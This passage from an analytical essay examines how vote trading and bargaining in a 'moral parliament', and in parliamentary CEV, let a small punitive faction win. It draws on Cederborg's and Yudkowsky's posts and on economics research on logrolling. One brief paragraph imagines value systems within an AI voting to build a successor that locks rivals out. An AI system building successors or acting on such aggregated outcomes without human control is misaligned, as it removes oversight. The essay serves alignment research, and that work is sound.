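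That line depends heavily on the bargaining weights. One contributor to the thread at first thought the two sides should have equal weights, because the fallback already gives the larger theory more, but later called this an over-simplification. If the formula multiplies the gains of all the individual delegates, larger theories get larger weights. With equal weights, the price in Case 1 falls from 10c to 2c, and the faction wins a majority even if the ninety care slightly more about punishment than about any other motion (up to about 110% as much). Newberry and Ord don't adopt a bargaining formula, so the faction could win or lose in their parliament.

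### Case 2: defenders bid against the faction

In the next case, the targeted group also has delegates, who hold a share d of the seats. Like the faction, they care only about the motion on punishment, and they offer all their other votes to anyone who will vote against punishing the group.

The indifferent delegates hold the remaining share, 1 − p − d. Suppose they sell all their votes on punishment and charge both sides the same price. Each side can then buy in proportion to what it has to spend, so the faction gets p/(p + d) of the votes for sale. Adding the votes it started with gives

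p + (1 − p − d) × p/(p + d) = p/(p + d)

With ten punitive delegates and five defenders, the faction has 90 votes to trade and the defenders have 45. Together they offer 135 votes for the indifferent delegates' 85 votes on punishment, or about 1.6 for each. The faction gets roughly 57 of these and ends with 67, while the defenders end with 33. The formula gives the same answer, 10/15 or two thirds. The indifferent delegates make up 85% of the parliament, but the faction's share of the vote is the same as if they had been absent.

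A contributor to the thread guessed, without working out the mathematics, that in a large parliament with many issues each vote would go according to the delegates who rank that issue above all others, since everyone else would trade away their votes on it. *Strategic vote trading under complete information* contains a similar formal result for votes sold for money before a two-party election. When each voter's satisfaction rises in proportion to their party's share of the vote, there is an equilibrium in which the keenest supporters of the two parties buy everyone else's votes between them. Each party's share is then proportional to how strongly its buyer feels. In the parliament, the ratio depends on seats instead, because delegates have only votes to trade. Five defenders who face torture can't gather as many votes as ten people who want to watch it, however much more the defenders have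 to lose.

If the group has no delegates, d is zero and the formula gives the faction everything, regardless of its size. That can't be right for very small factions, because the formula assumes that indifferent delegates sell all their votes. With no one bidding on the other side, the market-clearing price in Case 1 is exactly one, but for a faction of one delegate in a hundred it is only 0.09. Delegates will sell at that price only if they care less than a tenth as much about punishment as about another motion.

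The formula also ignores the ninety indifferent delegates' mild preference that nobody suffer. A delegate who trades with the faction has to vote for something he dislikes, while one who trades with the defenders votes as he would have anyway and only agrees not to deal with the faction. He will therefore accept less from the defenders, and c is the difference. If c is one half, the faction has to offer him about 1.8 votes and the defenders about 1.3, and the faction ends with 60 votes instead of 67. The two sides draw level only when c reaches 1.25, so the indifferent delegates would have to care more about the group than about any other motion before the defenders had an even chance.

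Some delegates might refuse to sell to the faction at any price while still spending their other votes on their own concerns. If a share h of the parliament does this, the faction's share falls to

p(1 − h)/(p + d)

With ten punitive delegates and five defenders, 25 such refusals bring the faction's share of the vote down to one half. Five more delegates who spent everything on the group's defence would have had the same effect, so in this case one active defender is worth five delegates who only refuse. Refusals also make selling more tempting to those who refuse, because the price of a vote on punishment rises from 1.6 to 2.25 when 25 delegates withdraw from the market. If the group has no defenders, half the parliament must refuse before the faction loses its majority.

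Ten defenders could hold ten punitive delegates to a tie, but only by giving the indifferent delegates all their influence over resources, animals and every other issue. Arbital's vegans willingly make a similar trade to advance a cause they chose, whereas members of a targeted group would make it only to keep the position they had before the punitive faction arrived.

### Case 3: the other delegates are divided

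In Case 1, the ninety non-punitive delegates disagreed only about how much to demand for their votes. Suppose instead that they form two blocs of 45, A and B, which take opposite sides on all nine other motions. The ten punitive delegates have no strong views on those motions and would split their votes five to each side, so each of the nine would be tied at 50 to 50.

The faction offers to trade its votes on the nine motions for votes on punishment, one for one. Bloc A takes 45 votes, five on each motion, that would have gone to B. Bloc B takes the other 45, which would have gone to A. Each motion is still tied at 50 to 50, but all ninety delegates in the two blocs have traded away their votes on punishment, which passes 100 to 0. The blocs have gained nothing on the nine motions they care about, and the group suffers.

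Neither bloc made a mistake. Let the unit be a delegate's stake in one of the nine motions, and let c be 0.2, so that punishment matters a fifth as much as one motion to each of the ninety. Buying five votes on each motion raises a bloc's chance of winning by 5 points on all nine, a gain of 0.45. In exchange, the bloc gives up 45 votes on punishment, a loss of 0.45 × 0.2 = 0.09. The net gain is 0.36 whatever the other bloc does. The table shows how a member of each bloc fares compared with no trade at all.

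| | Bloc B sells its votes on punishment | Bloc B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc A sells its votes on punishment | A −0.18, B −0.18 | A +0.36, B −0.54 |
| Bloc A refuses | A −0.54, B +0.36 | A 0, B 0 |

Bloc A does better by selling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both sell and end up in the top left corner of the table, where each is worse off than if neither had sold. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises for any value of c between zero and one.

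The problem arises because a trade affects people who take no part in it. When a member of A sells his vote, he considers his own gain on resources and his slight distaste for the punishment, but not B's loss on resources. This can happen under majority rule too. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, credit Riker and Brams with a 1973 example in which every trade benefits the two voters who make it, yet all the voters end up worse off.

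*Strategic Vote Trading in Power Sharing Systems* (Xefteris and Ziros, 2017) shows that vote trading improves voters' welfare when their satisfaction rises in proportion to vote shares, much as it does under proportional chances voting. This does not contradict Case 3, because the paper's voters sell for money in a single election and keep what they receive, whereas in Case 3 the payment is itself a vote, which the other bloc's purchases cancel out. The theorem also concerns only voters' welfare, which would include the punitive delegates' satisfaction and leave out a targeted group without votes.

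Real parliaments would probably fall between Case 1, where the ninety agree on everything, and Case 3, where they agree on nothing. Suppose they agree on g of the nine motions and split evenly on the others, and that the faction would otherwise have opposed them on those g motions. If they sell all their votes on punishment at one for one, each of the ninety gains 0.1 on every agreed motion and nothing on the rest, and loses 0.9c on punishment. They expect to come out ahead only if c is less than g/9. With three agreed motions, for example, the trade harms all ninety if they care more than a third as much about punishment as about another motion, yet each still has reason to sell as long as c is below one.

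When the rest of the parliament is divided into two blocs, the faction can also trade its votes on other motions without making threats. In Case 1, those votes were worthless if the faction would otherwise have abstained. Here they are valuable even if it would otherwise abstain, because either bloc could use them to beat the other.

The blocs could avoid this loss by making a binding pact not to sell their votes, which would move both from −0.18 to 0. The pact has to be binding because each bloc could gain 0.36 by breaking it while the other kept its word. A parliament that can enforce the sale of a vote should be able to enforce a promise not to sell one, and nothing in Newberry and Ord's rules forbids such a promise. The ninety could make it before the faction approached them.

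It is less certain that they would all sign. If bloc A had 60 delegates and bloc B 30, and the faction again sold its 90 votes at one for one, A would buy 60 of them and B 30. Bloc A's share on each motion would rise from 65% to 66.7%. Each of its members would gain 0.15 over the nine motions and lose 0.9c from the punishment. If c were below one sixth, A would prefer to let the faction impose the punishment, and B could not stop it by refusing alone, because the faction and A together hold 70 votes.

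Contributors to the thread discussed a similar pact to prevent most of the value systems in an AI from voting to build a successor that left out the rest. One contributor thought that each value system would have reason to renounce such votes before it knew which proposals would come up, unless it expected to lock its opponents out before they could do the same to it.

### Whether the parliament caps a faction's power

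Newberry and Ord say that a theory "cannot get more sway overall simply by treating more situations as having high stakes", and they conclude that the parliament avoids fanaticism. As a statement about totals, the claim is correct in all three cases. The ten punitive delegates begin with 100 votes out of 1,000, ten on each of ten motions. When they trade at one for one they still have 100 votes at the end. (At other prices the number changes, but what they have to spend doesn't.)

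The protection is stronger than claimed in one respect, because a theory that treats more situations as high-stakes becomes weaker in each. Suppose the ten care equally about several motions and not at all about the rest, and can trade votes one for one.

| Motions the faction cares about | Votes it can gather on each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 |

The top row shows the problem. A cap on total votes doesn't limit the share of them that a faction can use on one motion, and a faction with a single concern gains most from this. Bostrom described a weak theory as getting its way on some issues "by sacrificing its influence on other issues". Delegates who care only about punishment would lose nothing they value by doing this, whereas a utilitarian minority would, because utilitarians have views about nearly everything a person does.

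So the parliament stops a theory with tiny credence from deciding every motion it has an opinion about, as it could under maximising expected choiceworthiness. But this is much less reassuring to someone who worries about fanaticism because a small minority might impose something horrible once.

One contributor to the thread explained the mechanism in 2014. Each faction's power "is capped", the contributor wrote, so a faction with an extreme opinion on one issue can express it only by becoming more willing to trade other things away. The contributor suspected that the parliament was therefore equivalent to a scoring rule, in which each theory would rate the options on a scale of fixed size and the parliament would add up the ratings. A theory could then raise its score for one option only by flattening the differences among the others.

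If the suspicion were right, banning trades would not help the targeted group. Suppose each delegate in Case 1 has ten points to divide among the ten motions in proportion to his stakes. The ten punitive delegates put all 100 of their points on punishment. If c is 0.2, each of the other ninety puts about 0.22 points against it, for a total of fewer than 20. The faction wins without trading because it can concentrate its fixed amount of influence on one motion, and it would keep winning until c reached about 1.1.

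A reply in the thread found that trading nevertheless differs from scoring, because it gives a smaller theory more influence over the decision that matters most to it. In the reply's example, a person has two thirds credence in one theory and one third in another, and will face one of two decisions but doesn't yet know which. The theories disagree about both. The first decision matters twice as much as the second under the larger theory, and half as much under the smaller one. If the person adds up scores on scales of equal size, the larger theory prevails on the first decision and the second is a tie, because two thirds times one equals one third times two. The Nash bargaining solution with equal weights also decides the first in favour of the larger theory, but it gives the smaller theory a 75% chance of prevailing on the second. If the weights are proportional to credence, that chance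 is still two thirds.

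## What research on vote trading in legislatures and laboratories shows

Economists and political scientists have studied vote trading since the late 1950s, mostly in committees that decide by majority rule. Delegates in a moral parliament, by contrast, know one another's stakes, keep their promises, and believe that a lottery will settle each motion. Some findings about committees still apply to these delegates, but others fail because of the lottery.

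### The case for logrolling

Logrolling has a poor reputation because legislators who trade votes may go against their constituents' wishes. The political scientist Arthur Bentley defended it in 1908 as the most characteristic thing legislatures do. Casella and Palfrey (2017) note in *Trading Votes for Votes* that systematic evidence is scarce, partly because legislators don't want to publicise their trades. In the 1990s Thomas Stratmann looked for votes in the US Congress that went against the interests of a member's constituents, and attributed a substantial fraction of them to trading.

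The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock made the main theoretical case for logrolling, or vote trading, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Like Bostrom after them, they valued trading because it gives weight to how strongly people feel. According to Casella and Macé, Tullock also thought logrolling would rid majority voting of Condorcet cycles, in which every option loses to some other option.

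Tullock's 1959 example shows how logrolling can waste money. The farmers of a township vote on repairs to local roads, and all of them pay for each repair through their taxes. Suppose there are 100 farmers, each with his own road. A repair costs 100, or 1 per farmer, but is worth only 60 to the farmer who uses the road. In separate votes, every repair would lose by 99 to 1. But 51 farmers can agree to vote for one another's repairs. Each of them then pays 51 in taxes for a repair worth 60 to him, while the other 49 farmers pay 51 each and get nothing. The township spends 5,100 on repairs worth 3,060.

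This pact requires only that the farmers keep their word, so delegates in a moral parliament could make a similar one. Its members would also benefit under proportional chances voting, because each member's repair would have a 51% chance of passing instead of 1%.

*Majority Rule, Game Theory, and Pareto Optimality*, a chapter of Buchanan and Tullock's book, defines a change as increasing a group's welfare if at least one member gains and none loses. The road pact fails this test because the 49 farmers outside it lose. A trade that condemns a targeted group could still pass it if the group has no delegates.

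### Trades that leave everyone worse off

William Riker and Steven Brams replied to the optimists in "The Paradox of Vote Trading" (1973). In their best-known example, which Casella and Macé reproduce, three voters decide six motions by majority rule. The table shows each voter's gain or loss if a motion passes. If it fails, every voter gets 0.

| | X | Y | W | Z | T | V | All six pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
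| Voter 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | −4 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Voter 3 | −4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −4 | 2 |

Two of the three voters favour each motion, so without trading all six pass and everyone scores 2. Voter 2 then gives voter 3 his vote on X in return for voter 3's vote on Y, and both motions fail. The two traders' scores rise from 2 to 4, and voter 1's falls from 2 to −4. Voters 1 and 2 make a similar trade on W and Z, and voters 1 and 3 on T and V. Each trade raises both traders' scores by 2 and lowers the third voter's by 6. After all three trades, all six motions have failed and everyone scores 0.

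The lottery in proportional chances voting makes this worse. Each motion starts with a two-thirds chance of passing, which gives every voter an expected score of 1.33. The same three trades halve that score. The voters then have reason to make three more, because a vote on a losing motion still affects its chances. After six trades, every motion is certain to fail. Knowing this in advance wouldn't stop them, because each trade is worth the same to the pair who make it whatever the others do, as it was for the two blocs whose purchases cancelled out.

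In 1975 Uslaner and Davis found the paradox under a unanimity rule too, in an article with the same main title as Riker and Brams's, *The Paradox of Vote Trading*. The paradox can therefore still arise in a parliament that requires consensus, as Dale and Saad's does. McKelvey and Ordeshook also observed such losses in a laboratory in 1980, according to *Competitive Equilibrium in Markets for Votes* (Casella, Llorente-Saguer and Palfrey, 2012).

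One reply is that the three voters could all agree to undo their trades. *Trading Votes for Votes: A Dynamic Theory* (Casella and Palfrey, 2019) supports this by proving that if any set of voters can make a deal, including all of them together, trading cannot stop at an outcome when another would be better for everyone. Delegates who keep their promises should be able to make such deals.

But this reply works only when everyone has lost. Casella and Macé describe another way the example could go, in which voters 2 and 3 trade with each other again after the trade on X and Y, this time on W and V. They now have 5 each and voter 1 has −8. No further trade would benefit everyone whose votes it required, so voter 1 can't trade out of the loss. A punitive faction that has won the vote on punishment by trading is in the same position as voters 2 and 3. The delegates who traded their votes to it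 may all regret the result, but the faction has no reason to reverse it.

### Whether trading stops, and where

Each trade changes what other voters can gain from trading, so Riker and Brams suspected that trading might never end without restrictions. John Ferejohn surveyed the field in 1974 and concluded that "we really know very little theoretically about vote trading". Theorists mostly dropped the subject for the next forty years.

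In Casella and Palfrey's model, votes are like paper ballots that change hands permanently, and a motion can only pass or fail. Voters agree to a trade if it would make all of them better off if the committee voted immediately. An allocation of votes is "stable" when no such trade remains. Casella and Palfrey proved that some sequence of trades always leads to a stable allocation. If every available trade has some chance of happening, the committee will eventually reach a stable allocation. If only pairs can trade, and they exchange no more votes than they need to, every sequence of trades ends.

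The proof uses a score for each voter, which multiplies the votes he holds on each motion by his stake in it and adds up the results:

score = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₖvₖ

Here x₁ is the size of his stake in the first motion, regardless of which side he is on, and v₁ is the number of votes he holds on it. In a simple swap, a voter gives up a vote on something that matters less to him for a vote on something that matters more, so his score rises. His score can't rise forever, because the committee has a fixed number of votes. In a larger deal, his score can fall, because he may accept a swap that is bad for him if he likes the effect of the other swaps. Casella and Palfrey give an example with seven voters in which a four-way deal and two later swaps bring everyone back to where they started.

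The argument is even simpler for a moral parliament. When two delegates on opposite sides of both motions swap votes, each delegate's expected gain under the lottery is the rise in their score divided by the number of votes cast on a motion. A swap that benefits both must therefore raise both scores, so trading between pairs of opponents must eventually stop.

A stable allocation can still be bad for a targeted group. Casella and Palfrey note that an allocation is stable if one voter holds a majority on every motion, because nobody can offer him anything. In Case 1, trading also stops once the ten punitive delegates have traded for as many votes on punishment as they can get.

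Tullock expected trading to lead not just to a stable outcome but to the Condorcet winner, the outcome that would beat every other in a pairwise majority vote, whenever one exists. But work by R. E. Park in 1967 implied that a Condorcet winner can only be the outcome the committee would reach without trading, so trades can at best return to it. Koehler (1975), in *Vote Trading and the Voting Paradox*, argued that vote trading requires the same preferences as a majority cycle. If so, there would never be a Condorcet winner for trading to displace. Casella and Palfrey found a counterexample in their model, with five voters and three motions.

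| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| B passes | 1 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 |
| C passes | −3 | 4 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| Total without trading (all three pass) | 2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total after trading (only A passes) | 4 | −7 | 1 | −1 | 4 |

Voter 2 starts the trading by giving voter 3 a vote on B in order to defeat A. Voters 4 and 5 respond with a trade that revives A and B. Voters 1 and 3 then trade to defeat B and C, and nobody can improve on that. Voters 2, 4 and 5, a majority, were better off before the trading began, and voter 2 ends up with the worst of the eight possible outcomes.

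Casella and Palfrey showed that, with only two motions under majority rule, vote trading either leads back to the original outcome or reaches one that a majority prefers to it. This guarantee fails under the hidden plurality rule. Suppose ten punitive delegates have just one other motion to trade on, and the other ninety will give five votes on punishment for one vote on that motion. The ten trade their votes on it for 50 votes on punishment and win by 60 to 40, although the ninety would have won both motions if nobody had traded.

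Under majority rule, the ten delegates could not have gained anything by trading votes. Riker and Brams observed that a trade benefits both sides immediately only if each gives the other a vote that decides a motion, and ten delegates cannot decide a motion when the other ninety vote together.

### What committees did in the laboratory

Casella and Palfrey tested their theory at Columbia University in 2014 with 85 students in committees of five. Each committee decided two or three motions by majority rule. Every screen showed how many votes each member held on each motion and how many points he would earn if it went his way. For two or three minutes, with extra time after each trade, members could offer a vote on one motion for a vote on another. The computer then cast each vote the way its holder preferred. Like the imaginary delegates, the students knew one another's stakes and could not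 break a deal.

| | Two motions | Three motions, first version | Three motions, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds played, counting each committee separately | 51 | 70 | 70 |
| Trades predicted per round | 2 | 3 or 4 | 3 or 4 |
| Average trades observed per round | 2.25 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Rounds that ended in a stable allocation | 76% | 64% | 64% |
| Trades that immediately benefited both traders | 17% | 26% | 18% |

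The theory was good at predicting who would buy votes and who would sell them. It predicted that members with given stakes would end with extra votes on a motion in 14 cases and with fewer in 15, and on average they did so in all 29. The stability figures are weaker evidence than they look, because random trading often produces stable allocations too. In the published version of *Trading Votes for Votes*, Casella and Palfrey (2021) likewise found that the theory predicted the final allocations better than the individual trades.

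Trading changed the outcomes much less than it changed the votes. Members traded in 96% of rounds, yet the most common result in every version was the one they would have reached without trading. That result gave the committee its highest total earnings, so whenever trading changed the result, it lowered the total. On average, a trade was twice as likely to leave the traders worse off in the final result as better off.

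One reason for the inertia was that students collected votes on the motions they cared about most, even when they were already winning. This enlarged existing majorities and left fewer votes that could change a result. Casella and Palfrey suspect the students were guarding against later trades.

Under proportional chances voting, the same habit would be useful because every extra vote raises an option's chance of winning. A designer shouldn't expect the inertia of these committees to protect a targeted group.

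Distrust also makes vote trading harder in human committees. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy in which voters could not make binding trades but could support one another's motions in the hope that others would return the favor. They cooperated only partly, and early motions passed more often than later ones. A punitive faction in such a committee would find it hard to win votes by promising later support, whereas the imaginary delegates of a moral parliament keep their promises and would have no reason to distrust it.

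### When minorities win too often

Casella and Macé conclude that neither logrolling nor selling votes for money reliably improves welfare. They are more hopeful about systems in which each voter can shift his own votes between decisions without a trading partner. But a punitive faction can concentrate its votes under such a system too, as in the example with ten points per delegate.

Research on selling votes for money bears most directly on when a minority has too much power. In a 2014 model by Casella and Turban, everyone knows which voters belong to the majority and which to the minority, and the voter who cares most on each side tries to buy control. The minority wins more often than it would if the side with more at stake always won. As the electorate grows, the minority's chance of winning approaches one half, no matter how small its share of the voters. An experiment with two voters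 against three confirmed that the minority won too often and that the group did worse than under majority rule. When a leader bargained for each side instead, the minority won too rarely, but the group did better than under majority rule.

The figure of one half does not apply to a moral parliament, where a tiny faction soon runs out of votes to trade. The contrast between individual sellers and a leader is more useful because it fits the calculation for Case 1, where the ninety could demand much more in return if they negotiated as a bloc.

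Xefteris and Ziros's more favourable result for vote trading assumes that voters don't know one another's preferences. When voters do know them, as delegates in a moral parliament would, Casella and Macé report that trade can leave welfare lower than it would be without trade. Tsakas and colleagues tested the favourable case in a laboratory in 2020 and found gains overall, though some voters lost in the long run.

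A minority can also win through control of the agenda. Câmara and Eguia (whose 2017 paper Casella and Macé summarise) imagine three voters and three proposals. Each voter gains 3 from his own proposal and loses 2 from each of the others, so all three fail in separate votes. An agenda setter cuts every proposal in half and puts three bills to the vote, each combining halves of two proposals. Two voters get a net gain of 0.5 from each bill, so they pass it. Together, the bills enact all three proposals in full and leave every voter worse off by 1.

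An agenda setter can also take a bill that most voters want and attach something they all mildly dislike, which could be the punishment of a small group. Newberry and Ord's parliament has some protection against this because any delegate can propose the same bill without the punishment, but a parliament would lack that protection if one delegate or official wrote the ballot.

None of these models and experiments deals with people who want others to suffer. One voter's gain often causes another's loss, but only as a side effect. Casella and Palfrey's theorems allow stakes of any size, so they would still apply to a punitive voter, provided that what he wants on one motion doesn't depend on the result of another. The students in the experiments traded votes for a few dollars, and the only harm they did was to reduce other players' winnings. Their behaviour is poor evidence of how many people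 would sell a vote to someone who meant to use it for torture.

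## Calculating what a punitive faction can obtain within a single vote

A faction that trades across motions gains votes for punishment by offering its votes on other motions. If the parliament votes only once, the faction has no other votes to trade, but it can still offer to drop its first choice in favour of something less terrible. This kind of bargain works best when the other delegates dread the punishment, whereas trades across motions are easiest when they care little about it.

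### A certain punishment in place of a small chance of a worse one

Thomas Cederborg described such a bargain in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), a post about parliamentary CEV. He assumes that every person has a delegate who represents them perfectly, so the problem can't come from misunderstanding what people want. He has the delegates vote only once, on which successor AI to build, to avoid the cycles that separate votes can produce. The successor would settle everything else, so there are no other motions on which to trade votes.

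Suppose 1% of the population are fanatics, who think that everyone else is a heretic and want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. All the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the vote, so the fanatics' delegates expect a 1% chance of the maximum punishment if they vote for it. They would exchange that small chance for a large chance of a lesser punishment. The heretics' delegates also expect this 1% chance of the maximum, and they can remove it only by joining the fanatics' delegates in voting for the lesser punishment. If most heretics would find a small chance of the maximum worse than a large chance of the lesser punishment, most of their delegates agree.

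Under the hidden plurality rule, the lesser punishment then wins because nearly everyone has voted for it. If the talks had failed, 99% of the delegates would have voted for something pleasant and the fanatics would have got nothing, so the heretics suffer to avoid a punishment that had no chance of winning. With a real lottery, the deal would at least spare them a 1% chance of the maximum punishment.

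The lesser punishment can still be extreme. Cederborg requires only that a clever enough AI could think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates 10^15 minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible. It then subjects each mind to the most horrific treatment the heretic can comprehend, for 10^15 subjective years. The maximum punishment is worse because the AI isn't limited to what a human could comprehend when devising it.

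A heretic's delegate might nevertheless rate the lesser punishment as almost perfect. Suppose he values a good future at 1, the lesser punishment at −1,000 and the maximum punishment at −1 billion. On a scale where the maximum punishment is 0 and the good future is 1, the lesser punishment scores about 0.999999. This is why Cederborg writes that, under the negotiation rules, the heretics would count as essentially indifferent between the lesser punishment and the outcome they want. If nobody could vote for the maximum, the lesser punishment would be the worst option and would score 0.

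### Why the fanatics are not bluffing

The ban on blackmail that Bostrom wanted would not protect the heretics, because the fanatics would vote for the maximum punishment even if nobody else could hear them or respond. Cederborg calls their position non-strategic and normative, and compares it to the common belief that heretics deserve eternal torture in hell. In a reply to a commenter, he added that the fanatics would consider an AI unethical if it let heretics go unpunished, and would see a world shaped by such an AI as dark. In the negotiation, they only have to say truthfully how they will vote and offer to vote for something milder.

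Yudkowsky had earlier worried that a delegate might threaten to adopt some extremely negative policy to gain leverage over the others. A contributor to the 2014 LessWrong thread pointed out that the lottery makes this worse. If a delegate threatened to vote "no" on something important, the others would desperately try to buy his vote, because even one vote against has some chance of winning. The contributor thought this would happen unless the voting rule assured delegates that a lone objector could not cause trouble.

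Some defences against threats don't stop a faction that sincerely wants to punish. For example, a designer could treat every outcome worse than the fallback, which is what happens without an agreement, as equal to it. Nobody could then gain by threatening to make things worse than the fallback. But the fanatics don't need to make things worse, because the fallback already includes a 1% chance that they get their way.

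A threat may also become a sincere wish over time. If an AI reads people's wishes directly from their brains, they can't lie to it, but they can try to change what they want. Someone who learned that a desire to hurt others brings influence could set out to acquire that desire, and by the time of the vote he would be sincere. He might later be unhappy with the change, even though it gave him the influence he originally wanted.

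### When the others would give up everything

In a note he added to Arbital's article on CEV in 2023, Yudkowsky calls people like the fanatics "spoilants". They sincerely want to invert other people's utility functions, wanting most whatever others want least, or they have another aim that happens to have the same effect. He attributes their power to what he calls negative skew, which means that with the same resources, someone who wants to hurt you can do far more harm than someone who wants to help you can do good. In his example, the harm is −100 and the good is at most +1.

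Suppose that 1% of the population would create a hell for everyone but themselves. The other 99% value heaven at 1, nothing at 0 and hell at −100. Without an agreement, they expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

If the 1% took all the resources in the universe and used them for a harmless purpose of their own, the 99% would get 0. That is slightly better than −0.01, so the 99% would prefer to give up all the resources.

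In general, let the faction have a share p of the delegates, and let hell be H times as bad as heaven is good. The others expect (1 − p) − pH without an agreement, and this is zero or less when

H ≥ (1 − p)/p

| Punitive share of the delegates | How bad hell must be, compared with how good heaven is |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 times |
| 1 in 10 | 9 times |
| 1 in 100 | 99 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 times |
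| 1 in 10 million | Nearly 10 million times |

One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* thought a smaller example would have been clearer, and suggested five people, one of them a sadist, and two goods, cake and spanking. Suppose each of the other four values the cake at 1 and a spanking at −5. If the group can't agree, each of them expects 0.8 from cake and −1.0 from spanking, for a total of −0.2, so they would rather let the sadist have all the cake.

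Yudkowsky conceded that Cederborg had given more than enough reason not to use such a lottery as the fallback. He added that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He also doubted that unenhanced humans should try to implement it, even with a long time to think about it.

### Why more harmful wishes bring more power

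The threshold gives the point at which the others would surrender everything, but a faction can obtain a good deal below it. Suppose that the value of the future to the 99% is proportional to the resources they keep. If they give up a share s, they are left with 1 − s, and they prefer this to the fallback as long as s is less than

p(1 + H)

For a faction with 1% of the delegates, this works out as follows.

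| How bad the faction's first choice is for the others | Largest share of the future they would give up |
|---|---|
| 0 (it leaves them with nothing, but does not hurt them) | 1% |
| 10 times as bad as heaven is good | 11% |
| 50 times | 51% |
| 99 times or more | 100% |

People who want resources for a harmless hobby could therefore get at most a share proportional to their numbers. If they also wanted to torture everyone else, they could ask for up to a hundred times as much. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* makes the same point with the example of Bill, who believes that all other humans deserve to suffer. The others have to offer Bill concessions to stop him from voting for this, and the more serious the harm he wants to inflict, the more he can ask for.

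This formula sets an upper limit, and the faction might settle for much less. Suppose the 1% value their hell twice as highly as having all the resources for harmless use. A 1% chance of hell is then worth as much to them as 2% of the resources, so they would accept any larger share. If hell is worth −100 to everyone else, any share between 2% and 100% would leave both sides better off than the fallback. The Nash bargaining solution gives the faction about 3% if each side is weighted by its number of delegates, and just over half if the sides are weighted equally.

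To get the whole future, the faction would have to convince the others that it would turn down anything less. That would be a bluff, since it prefers 3% to the lottery. A parliament that successfully banned bluffing could therefore reduce how much the others have to concede to the faction, though the faction's wish to create a hell would still entitle it to some concession.

Some factions would accept only an offer that included some suffering, as the offer does in Cederborg's version. If the 1% valued their hell more than a hundred times as highly as harmless ownership of the entire universe, they would prefer their 1% chance of the hell to that ownership.

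### How much suffering would satisfy both sides

Cederborg stipulates that the fanatics would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. Much depends on this assumption, which does not follow from their wanting heretics to suffer as much as possible.

Take a faction with 1% of the delegates again, but let hell be worth −1,000 to everyone else. Without an agreement, the others expect 0.99 − 10 = −9.01. Suppose the compromise is a good future in which the AI also inflicts an amount of harm h on them. This is worth 1 − h, so they accept it as long as

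1 − h ≥ −9.01, or h ≤ 10.01

If the fanatics value harm in proportion to its amount, a 1% chance of inflicting 1,000 is worth the same to them as inflicting 10 for certain, so they demand at least 10. The two sides can agree only on an amount between 10 and 10.01. This range exists because hell would also deprive the others of their good future, a loss that matters to them but not to the fanatics.

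The bargain is much easier to reach if the fanatics care less about each additional unit of harm. If the value they place on harm equals its square root, hell is worth about 31.6 to them, and a 1% chance of hell is worth about 0.316. A guaranteed harm of 0.1 is also worth about 0.316, so they would accept any guaranteed harm above 0.1. Both sides gain from any guaranteed harm between 0.1 and 10.01.

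The compromise might also replace the good future instead of adding to it, perhaps because the punishment uses all the resources. The compromise is then worth −h to the others, who accept an h of at most 9.01. Fanatics who value harm in proportion to its amount still want at least 10, so there is no deal. Everyone votes for their first choice, and the good future wins by 99 votes to 1.

| How the fanatics value harm | Least harm they accept | Added to a good future (others accept up to 10.01) | In place of a good future (others accept up to 9.01) |
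|---|---|---|---|
| By its square root | 0.1 | Deal | Deal |
| In proportion | 10 | Deal, but only just | No deal |
| By its square | 100 | No deal | No deal |

Fanatics in the bottom row care more about each additional unit of harm than about the one before. They would rather gamble on the maximum than accept anything the others could offer, and under the hidden plurality rule they lose. According to *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, any group that wants to hurt everyone else as much as possible has the greatest advantage. That is right about what the others would concede, but the group also has to be willing to accept less than the maximum, so the most dangerous faction in this parliament is one that has an extreme first choice and is fairly easy to satisfy.

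This creates a difficulty for Yudkowsky's definition. A spoilant who exactly inverted the utility function of a united majority could not make a deal with it, because any outcome the majority preferred to the fallback would be worse for the spoilant by the same amount. Yudkowsky's other kind of spoilant, whose aims happen to be terrible for everyone else, can often be satisfied in a way that harms others less.

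Even when both sides can gain, how much harm they agree on depends on how they bargain. In the square-root case, the Nash solution with weights proportional to delegates gives a harm of about 0.19, which leaves the others with 0.81, still a fairly good future. With equal weights, it gives a harm of about 3.7, which leaves the others at −2.7, worse than having nothing at all.

A compromise must also get the most votes to take effect under the hidden plurality rule. The delegates don't know this. Fanatics who value harm in proportion to its size consider a harm of 20 with half the votes as good as a harm of 10 with all of them, so they might agree to a plan that falls just short of winning. Square-root fanatics would much rather have the smaller harm with all the votes. The attitude that makes them willing to compromise therefore also leads them to seek the near-unanimous vote that Cederborg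 describes.

So the argument requires two conditions besides a lottery and some hateful people. The others must fear the faction's first choice much more than they value a good future, and the faction must be willing to accept something the others fear less. A united majority has little or no room to make a deal with fanatics who value harm in proportion to its amount, or who care more about each additional unit.

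### Heretics who turn on one another

However, the majority may not be united. In reply to a commenter who doubted that the heretics would accept the lesser punishment, Cederborg divided them equally into mild heretics, who are willing to convert, and severe heretics, who are not. The fanatics propose to spare anyone who converts and to hurt the rest as much as possible within some limits, such as restrictions on the minds that the AI may create and torture to hurt them.

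A mild heretic has good reason to accept, because that is the only way he can remove the chance that a powerful AI will one day hurt him as badly as it can. The severe heretics could try to win him back, but they can't remove that chance, because it comes from the fanatics' votes.

If the fanatics have 1% of the delegates and each group of heretics has 49.5%, the proposal gets 50.5% of the votes. The severe heretics vote for a future without punishment, which gets 49.5%. The proposal wins under the hidden plurality rule, and the AI tortures almost half the population.

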